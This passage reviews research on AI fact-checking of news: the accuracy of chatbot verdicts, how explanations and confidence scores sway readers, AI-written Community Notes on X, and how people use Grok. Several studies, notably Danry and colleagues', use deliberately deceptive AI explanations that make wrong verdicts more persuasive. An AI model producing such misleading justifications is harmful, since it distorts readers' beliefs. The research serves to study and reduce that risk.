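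Longer answers give a model more chances to make a false claim. *NewsBench* (2026) tested AI models with web search on news questions, using the versions available on 10 May 2026. An answer failed if any checkable claim in it was false. ChatGPT passed 91.1% of the time, Claude 58.9% and Grok 57.1%. An answer can fail this test and still reach the right verdict, but the false detail may mislead the reader about something else.

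Human fact-checkers often disagree about social media posts, so it can be unclear whether a warning is wrong. Renault and colleagues compared ratings of 100 posts and found that human fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time. The Grok bot on X agreed with them 54.5% of the time, and the Perplexity bot 57.7%. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly, outside X, agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

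Current models are right about most news claims when they can search for evidence, but their accuracy depends heavily on how a platform uses them. In a test by Chuai and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini without search flagged 47.8% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated true.

### Which harms would shrink?

A more accurate model would call fewer true headlines false and, more importantly, confirm far more of them. Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of true headlines and 90% of false ones, and each verdict has the effect estimated above from DeVerna and colleagues' experiment. Discernment would then rise by about 14 points, compared with about 1 point for the 2023 verdicts and 18 for perfect ones. Nearly 13 of the 14 points would come from true headlines. A platform that showed only warnings, without confirming true headlines, would lose most of this benefit.

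"Unsure" verdicts would become less common but would not disappear, because sometimes nobody knows yet whether a claim is true. When Xu and colleagues limited the evidence to what was available three days before the headline, human reviewers judged 84% of the claims impossible to settle. By the day of the headline, this had fallen to 36%, and the researchers had meant most of those claims to be ambiguous. GPT-5.2 was better than GPT-5.1 at recognising when the early evidence was insufficient, but it was less accurate once enough evidence was available. If "unsure" does make false stories more believable, more cautious models could cause this harm more often in the first hours of a story.

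Each wrong verdict could also become more persuasive as models improve, because readers would have better reason to trust them. By the log-odds rule, a wrong "false" label from a system that is right 80% of the time lowers a reader's confidence in a true story from 70% to 37%. If the system is right 95% of the time and the reader gives the label full weight, the same mistake lowers it to 11%. Mistakes would be a quarter as common, but the total belief lost to them would fall by only a little over half.

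A wrong verdict may be especially hard to resist when it comes with a fluent argument. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, by Si, Goyal and colleagues, reports an experiment with 80 crowdworkers in which models' explanations helped people check claims except when the explanations were convincingly wrong.

An accurate verdict also doesn't help readers who ignore it, as many who clicked the button in 2023 seem to have done when ChatGPT correctly called a headline false. Accuracy may not protect readers' own skill at judging news, either. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real, discussing their answers with an AI, and then judging new items alone. They were 21% more accurate on average with the AI's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it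 had fallen by 15.3%. Some of that fall could be boredom after a month of the same task. If it reflects a loss of skill, a better model could make the problem worse, because readers who rarely see it make a mistake have little reason to keep checking.

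## Does explaining the verdict help?

Explanations help readers reject wrong verdicts mainly by giving them something to check the verdict against, such as a source or the case for the other side. A one-sided argument or a high confidence score tends to make readers agree with the verdict, whether it is right or wrong. Explaining how the system works may make its labels slightly more effective, but the main experiment on this used a system that made no mistakes.

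### Four kinds of explanation

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, used the false headline "Planned Parenthood announced 'Abort-a-Palooza' on April 2". The table shows how four kinds of explanation might look under that headline. Their wording is invented, but the evidence in the third row comes from the experiment.

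| What the label explains | Example |
|---|---|
| How the system works | "Trained volunteers rate news stories, and an algorithm learns from their ratings." |
| Which features look suspicious | "Mocking language. Unfamiliar publisher." |
| What evidence contradicts the claim | "Planned Parenthood says it has announced no such event." |
| How confident the system is | "The system is 85% sure that this is false." |

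A platform can put the same account of how its system works under every flagged story, but readers can't use it to tell which verdicts are wrong. An explanation can also list the suspicious features of a particular story, though true stories can have those features too. Citing contradicting evidence addresses the claim itself. A confidence score is useful only if the system is right more often when the score is higher.

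### How the system works

In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) tested labels from a hypothetical system that combined ordinary people's ratings with machine learning. They asked 1,473 American social media users to rate from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to share each of 20 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no labels, another saw a plain label on every false headline, and a third saw the same label with an explanation of how the system worked.

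Without labels, participants were 0.27 points more willing to share true headlines than false ones. The plain label widened this gap by 0.135 points (p = .019), and the label with an explanation widened it by 0.217 (p < .001). The difference between the two labels was not significant (p = .110). These are Bayesian p-values, so the last one means that, under the model, there was about an 89% chance that adding the explanation helped at all.

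Both groups with labels had read a statement about how the system worked before they saw any headlines, so the experiment tested only whether repeating the explanation on every label helps. It may therefore understate the value of explaining the system.

The explanation may also have mainly affected how participants responded to headlines without labels. If the researchers' model uses false headlines as its baseline, as is usual, the two labels reduced sharing of false headlines almost equally, by 0.155 and 0.161 points. In that case, the explanation's advantage came from making participants more willing to share true headlines. Participants who understood the system may have had more confidence in the headlines it didn't label.

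Participants also answered six questions about their trust in the system's ability, benevolence and integrity. The explanation made no significant difference to that trust (p = .33), or even to how well participants felt they understood the labelling process. Epstein and colleagues conclude that explanations do not work by increasing trust. The data are consistent with that conclusion but can't establish it, because it isn't clear that the explanation had an effect of its own.

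### Which features look suspicious

In *Reliability Matters* (2024), Seo, Lee and colleagues tested the bar-chart label from the 2018 experiments on COVID-19 news. In three experiments, 2,692 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines on a scale from 1 to 7. Every false headline had a warning that an AI system disputed it. Under the warning, some participants also saw a chart that scored the story's content, its source and other users' comments.

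In the first experiment, a chart with blue bars showed how credible each factor was. Participants who saw it gave lower ratings overall (4.47, compared with 4.67 for the warning alone), but the drop was significant only for true headlines, which had no warning or chart. Seo and colleagues suggest that participants learned from the chart what to look for, then searched for false stories the system had missed.

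The second experiment added a chart whose red bars showed how false each factor was.

| Label on false headlines | Rating of false headlines | Rating of true headlines | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 3.17 | 5.48 | 5.49 |
| Warning and blue "credible" chart | 3.22 | 5.41 | 4.98 |
| Warning and red "false" chart | 2.89 | 5.33 | 5.18 |

The red chart lowered belief in false headlines. Belief in true headlines also fell, by about half as much, but that drop was not significant. The gap between the two ratings grew only from 2.31 to 2.44 points, and the labels had no significant effect on it (p = .316). The red chart may therefore have made participants more suspicious without helping them tell true headlines from false ones.

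Taken literally, the red chart gave weaker evidence against the headlines than the blue one. Both charts used the same scores, with two low bars and one high one, so a blue chart rated two of the three factors as not very credible, while a red chart rated two of them as not very false. Participants may have reacted partly to the colour and the word "false". They also paid some attention to the bars, since headlines averaged 2.72 when the red chart's high score was for content and 3.10 when it was for the comments.

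The mixed scores could also explain why the charts had so little effect. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared explanations based on a claim's wording with explanations based on its social context, such as who made it and how it spread. Participants judged claims more accurately when the two explanations agreed, but when the explanations conflicted, they did no better than with no explanation.

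In Seo and colleagues' third experiment, a simple statement about the system's reliability had a larger effect than either chart had in the second experiment. Participants read that the system would probably make a lot of mistakes for half of the headlines, and that it probably would not for the other half. The more favorable message raised ratings of true headlines from 5.35 to 5.68, while ratings of false ones barely changed (2.16 and 2.14). This makes sense, because the absence of a warning is stronger evidence that a headline is true if the system rarely misses false ones. But the system made no mistakes in either half, so participants were responding only to what the researchers told them.

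### Do explanations need to build trust?

In all three of these experiments, participants trusted the system less with a chart than without one, even when the chart lowered belief in false headlines.

For *User Perceptions and Trust of Explainable Machine Learning Fake News Detectors*, Shin and Chan-Olmsted (2023) surveyed 1,052 Americans in May 2021, after showing them an example of output from dEFEND, a detector that gives reasons for its verdicts. Trust was higher among people who thought the detector performed well (a standardised coefficient of 0.38, meaning trust was 0.38 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of perceived performance). It was also higher among those who thought the detector could work independently (0.31) or work with them as a team (0.12), and slightly lower among those who found it complex (−0.06).

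Trust was in turn the strongest predictor of whether people intended to use the detector (0.67). Part of that link probably comes from the questions, which were very similar. One trust item was "I would rely on it without hesitation", and one intention item was "I would use it without hesitation". The survey also can't show whether explanations increase trust, because everyone saw the same explained verdict.

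The studies of politically slanted chatbots suggested that distrust matters more when people choose a tool than when a platform shows its labels to everyone. If so, the survey and the experiments are compatible.

### What evidence contradicts the claim

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and participants could click to read the two documents it had relied on. One group also saw a written argument for the verdict, a second saw a written explanation of what made the system more or less certain, and a third saw neither. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

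| Written explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Argument for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for certainty or uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The groups did not differ significantly, so the written arguments did not clearly increase over-reliance. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations tied closely to the evidence make flaws easier to spot. That may be right, but all three groups could read the evidence, so the experiment did not test what happens without it.

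Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source. Written explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. Among participants who had no written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. People who trusted the system less relied more on the documents.

The researchers removed the sources' names and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Many participants still tried to judge each document's reliability from its format, language and especially its statistics. One usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing in the documents showed whether the sources were respectable. Numbers apparently made the evidence look authoritative, which is worrying because false claims can include numbers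 too.

Naming the source gives readers a better clue, and the evidence that it helps is more direct. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources made people less likely to accept wrong AI answers and more likely to accept correct ones. Warren and colleagues report that participants in that study opened a source only 22–28% of the time, and that the researchers had chosen high-quality sources. The presence of a credible source may therefore have mattered more than its content.

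### Confidence and detail

In Warren and colleagues' study, participants used 62.6% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 46.5% of those with a lower certainty. The researchers had balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were right no more often than the others. The score was therefore no help in deciding whether to accept a verdict, but it still influenced participants. Using high-certainty verdicts more often would be sensible if a system's certainty reflected its accuracy.

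The scores could also confuse readers. One verdict was "False" with 31% certainty, which a reader could reasonably take to mean the claim was probably true.

An answer's wording can also convey confidence. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans to judge factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI's response. The researchers had a language model write each response in a hedged, neutral or emphatic tone. They also varied the detail, from one citation and one fact to at least two citations, two facts and two statistics.

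On average, participants moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position when its tone was hedged, 15.6 when it was neutral and 13.2 when it was emphatic. More detail added about 3.7 points. Participants were also more likely to change sides completely when the wording was neutral than when it was hedged, but emphatic wording did not have this effect. Perhaps words like "undoubtedly" make readers wary.

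Participants' accuracy on the factual claims rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, but the AI was always right about those claims, so the experiment can't show how well people reject a detailed but wrong answer. The AI's tone did not depend on whether it was right, so the differences between tones came from style alone.

### Can an explanation make a wrong verdict more persuasive?

Danry and colleagues' experiment shows that explaining the verdict can help. In the news part of the study, 589 people rated headlines from 1 to 5, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their ratings. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

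A wrong "TRUE" verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and giving a reason added 0.32. Reasons also made wrong "FALSE" verdicts on true headlines more damaging. For the "Abort-a-Palooza" headline, the misleading reason was that Planned Parenthood had announced a bus tour for a campaign with a different name, which would not support the headline even if true. Participants were less persuaded by reasons that didn't logically support the verdict on a false headline. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not protect them from being misled.

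Whether explanations do more harm than good depends on how often the system is wrong and what the reader could have seen instead. Si and colleagues compared several kinds of help with difficult claims based on Wikipedia. ChatGPT's explanations gave the right answer for 78% of the claims. The first two columns of figures show how often participants judged claims correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was right. The last two give their calculated overall accuracy if the system were right 60% or 95% of the time and people responded the same way.

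| What participants saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Overall, system 60% right | Overall, system 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 56% | 60% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 69% | 78% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 66% | 84% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% | 69% | 85% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 66% | 72% |

When the explanation was wrong, participants who read it did worse than those who saw only the claim. If the system is right with probability m, the explanation does better overall than the passages when

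0.87m + 0.35(1 − m) > 0.79m + 0.54(1 − m)

This is true when m is above about 70%. A good system's explanations could therefore help readers overall but still mislead them badly when the system is wrong. Explanations were also faster to use than the passages, with participants taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half.

These estimates are rough because each group had only 16 people. No group saw a verdict without an explanation, so some of the harm may have come from the verdict alone. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes Warren and colleagues' experiment, warns that more powerful models could write more persuasive misleading explanations.

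Adding the passages to a wrong explanation raised accuracy only from 35% to 43%, which was not a statistically significant change. This is less encouraging than Warren and colleagues' result, but Si and colleagues gave people ten passages to read, rather than Warren's two documents, and made them choose between true and false. Evidence probably protects readers better when it is short and they can put off a decision.

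Showing participants arguments for both sides, instead of a one-sided explanation, raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the one-sided explanation was wrong. But it lowered accuracy by 14 points where that explanation was right, partly because ChatGPT could also argue convincingly for the wrong answer.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found a similar pattern with science and mathematics problems that participants couldn't easily solve themselves. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The shares of answers that participants accepted can be calculated from the published accuracy figures, and d′ here measures how well participants told right answers from wrong ones.

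| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% | 0.19 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.46 |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.58 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this, because d′, which measures that ability, was about the same for people who saw the model's full reasoning. The two groups differed more clearly in response bias. Full reasoning made people more willing to accept any answer, while two-sided arguments made them accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. With only 25 people in each group, even that difference is uncertain. If it holds for news, two-sided arguments would suit a system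 that is often wrong, but with a very accurate system, readers' rejection of correct verdicts would do more harm.

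## How do people respond to machine fact-checks on real platforms?

X users often ask chatbots whether posts are true, and the volunteers who rate Community Notes find AI-written notes at least as helpful as human-written ones. But these requests and ratings don't measure belief, and no field study seems to have tested whether people believe or share a post less after seeing a label attributed to a machine.

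### What readers see in late 2026

AI now drafts many of the notes that appear under posts on X. The platform accepted its first AI note writer in September 2025. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), AI wrote 13.9% of the notes displayed between then and March 2026. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes displayed, the news site Indicator reported. The largest AI writer, which comes from X's Community Notes team, wrote 52% of the notes displayed in June, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

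These notes aren't quite machine-learning warnings, because they don't name a machine as the judge and because people decide whether they appear. Miller and colleagues explain that purple text identifies a note as AI-generated on the form raters fill in and on the note's detail page. Someone who only reads the note under a post may never see that text.

Grok's involvement is much more obvious. A user tags the chatbot in a reply, and its answer appears publicly in the same conversation, usually within seconds. At busy times, X now limits these answers to paying subscribers.

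Meta's *Community Notes*, a page updated in September 2026, describes a similar note system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The system has replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States, and Meta is testing it in 16 Latin American countries, where the fact-checkers remain for now. The page describes contributors writing and rating the notes but doesn't mention AI writers. According to Miller and colleagues, TikTok and YouTube have also adopted features like Community Notes.

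### How a note gets displayed

To find notes that appeal to people "from different points of view", as X's help page puts it, the algorithm infers each contributor's viewpoint from their past ratings. It uses a model of this form:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning volunteers, all equally generous, rate two notes from 0 to 1. The left-leaning volunteers give note A a 1 and the right-leaning ones give it 0.2, while everyone gives note B 0.7. Note A has the higher average, 0.84 against 0.70. But the model attributes part of A's popularity to its slant and predicts that a centrist volunteer would give it only 0.6, so note B gets the higher helpfulness score.

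A note effectively needs ten ratings to be displayed. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show one.

The human raters catch some of the AI's mistakes. Columbia Journalism Review found AI-written notes with errors, including one that called Donald Trump a "private citizen", and the raters voted against displaying each of them.

### A field test of AI-written notes

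Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026, using posts that users had flagged as possibly misleading. A version of Grok searched the web and X for evidence, then GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on about half of the same posts, and 42,521 volunteers gave the AI and human notes a total of 108,169 ratings.

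The table shows the average share of ratings in which raters called a note helpful. The political groups are based on the algorithm's estimate of each rater's viewpoint, not on what raters said about themselves.

| Raters | AI-written notes | Human-written notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 11.5 points |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 12.8 points |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 5.7 points |

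Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes get better ratings across the political spectrum, but this is less certain for right-leaning raters than the table suggests. They also fitted a model that allows for some raters being more generous than others and some notes being better than others. In that model, on a scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored AI notes 0.098 higher, left-leaning raters 0.095 higher, and right-leaning raters only 0.012 higher (0.098 − 0.086).

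AI notes' advantage over human notes is also small when the same person rates both on the same post. Raters scored the two notes equally in 71.0% of these comparisons, the AI note higher in 15.8%, and the human note higher in 13.2%.

### Were the raters judging the note or its author?

X labelled the notes that AI had written, so the ratings may reflect raters' opinions of AI as well as of the notes themselves. The study had no group of raters who saw the same notes without the label.

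The reasons raters gave suggest that the notes' content mattered. Raters credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58.2% against 51.2%), and less often called them argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). The AI cited more links, and more of them went to outlets such as Reuters and the BBC. But the positive machine heuristic would also lead people to call a machine unbiased, whatever it wrote.

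The most common complaint that set AI notes apart from human ones was that the note wasn't needed. Among raters who had some criticism, 36.6% said this about AI notes and 25.7% about human ones. Li and Bakker found that this often happened when the AI mistook a joke, satire or personal opinion for a factual claim. These mistakes give some support to the negative stereotype that machines lack judgment.

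### Why do the display rates disagree?

X displayed 13.1% of Li and Bakker's AI notes but 18.0% of the human notes on the same posts. Two larger studies, by the R Street Institute and by De, Slaughter and colleagues (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026), found that X displayed a larger share of AI notes than human notes.

| Study | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
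|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker, one AI writer, same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| R Street Institute, all AI writers, all posts | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues, all AI writers, all posts | 14.1% | 9.0% |

Timing explains much of the difference in the first row. Li and Bakker's system received a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first and collected more ratings. When the two were written within an hour of each other, there was no real difference between the rates (21.6% for AI notes and 22.8% for human notes).

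The other two rows probably overstate how well AI writers do compared with people. AI writers have a daily quota that grows when their notes succeed, which rewards choosing posts where a note is likely to be accepted. People can write about any post, including those that hardly anyone sees. In R Street Institute's data, 17.6% of human notes also said that the post was not misleading, and X never displays such notes. Leaving them out raises the human rate from 8.9% to about 10.8%.

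In February 2026 X also introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and contributors help to revise. X displayed only 1.8% of them, even though readers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment preferred corrections from a human and an AI together. The low rate may mainly reflect a lack of attention, since the typical Collaborative Note had just five raters, too few for most to qualify for display. Contributors did resist the use of AI in Community Notes in 4.8% of the suggestions they submitted.

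### How people use Grok

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, analysed a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X between March and May 2025. In 79.8% of them, the user was replying to an existing post. Requests for information made up 36.6% and requests to verify a claim 17.8%. In the sample, 76.8% of users called on Grok just once, which suggests that most were only trying it out, or at least didn't make a habit of it. Grok's answers typically reached small audiences.

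Renault and colleagues counted only requests for fact-checks. According to Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026), the later version of that study counted 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

The later version also includes three professional fact-checkers' ratings of 188 posts, up from 100. Grok-3's ratings matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers' ratings matched each other (59.3%).

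The verdict a user gets can depend on which chatbot they ask. When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other false. If Republicans and Democrats keep choosing different chatbots, some of them will get opposite verdicts on the same post.

### Asking for a verdict instead of being shown one

In most experiments on warnings, researchers decided who saw a label. On X, the people who get a verdict from Grok are mainly those who asked for one, and they differ from other readers even before Grok answers. If they believe a post less than other readers do, they may have asked because they already doubted it. DeVerna and colleagues' experiment had the same problem with participants who chose to open ChatGPT's fact-checks.

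People who sincerely ask for a fact-check are probably unsure, and by the log-odds rule a verdict shifts their belief more than it would if they were nearly certain. A requested verdict could therefore help the person who asked more than an attached label helps the average reader. But requested verdicts don't reach the readers who most need a warning, those who believe a false post too firmly to ask about it.

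To see what people are unsure about, Wack and Warren collected 47,899 replies, a 10% sample of those asking Grok "is this true" or something similar in January and February 2026. Of the posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. Some of these ratings will be wrong, though Perplexity agreed with about four in five of those it could check. So people often question accurate posts, and Grok can reassure them.

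Contributors to X's Community Notes wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, but X's rules prevented it from displaying any of them. Withholding these notes could be a large loss, because nearly all of the benefit of human fact-checks in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment came from confirming true headlines. Only 3.3% of the questioned posts had a displayed note of any kind.

However, Grok's answers often give readers little to check. In total, 30.4% named a source or included a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

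### Requests that aren't questions

Some people tag Grok to mock whoever wrote the post. They already have an opinion and want others to see the answer. Wack and Warren had a language model sort the requests, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. If a "false" verdict lowered sincere askers' belief by 20 points and had no effect on the rest, the average drop among everyone who asked would be about 15 points.

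Using Grok may also let people correct somebody without starting a fight. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that relied on Grok. Within a day, 72% of the self-written corrections had drawn at least one personal attack, while none of those that relied on Grok had.

The difference is striking but probably exaggerated. The Grok group included replies that only asked whether a claim was true, which is less provocative than telling someone they are wrong. A correction also needed at least one reply to be included. Grok's own answer may have counted as that reply, so some corrections in the Grok group could have drawn no attacks because nobody else responded.

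### What nobody has measured

A volunteer can rate a note helpful because it confirms what they already thought, and a user can ask Grok about a post and ignore the answer, so neither action shows that a fact-check changed someone's belief. Renault and colleagues measured belief in a survey experiment, not on X. De and colleagues leave the effect of Collaborative Notes on engagement with posts to future research.

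The closest field evidence comes from notes written before X allowed AI writers. Miller and colleagues cite Slaughter and colleagues' finding that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and an earlier study by Chuai and colleagues in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. AI-written notes might well have a similar effect, since they look much like human-written ones under a post and have passed the same vote. But readers may take them for human work, so such an effect wouldn't show how people respond to a machine's warning.

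A note can't affect sharing that happened before it appeared. *Needs More Ratings* reports that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. If reposts follow the same pattern, a 46% cut in the remaining 20% would reduce the total by only about 9%. AI can help by writing notes sooner, and X's AI writer was first on 60% of the posts where somebody else also proposed a note. But the vote still takes time. Among notes that reached a verdict, the median wait after writing was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, according to R Street Institute.

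Machine fact-checks could also affect readers indirectly, by changing how much fact-checking people do. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that Community Notes had fewer contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes than expected in the three months after Grok arrived on X. The expected levels were based on only three months of earlier data, so something else may have caused the decline. Since then, AI writers have helped raise the number of notes displayed each day by 86%.

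X could fairly easily test how readers respond to being told that a note is AI-generated. It could show the "AI generated" text under displayed notes to a random half of readers, compare how often each half reposts the post, and ask a sample of each half whether they believe it.
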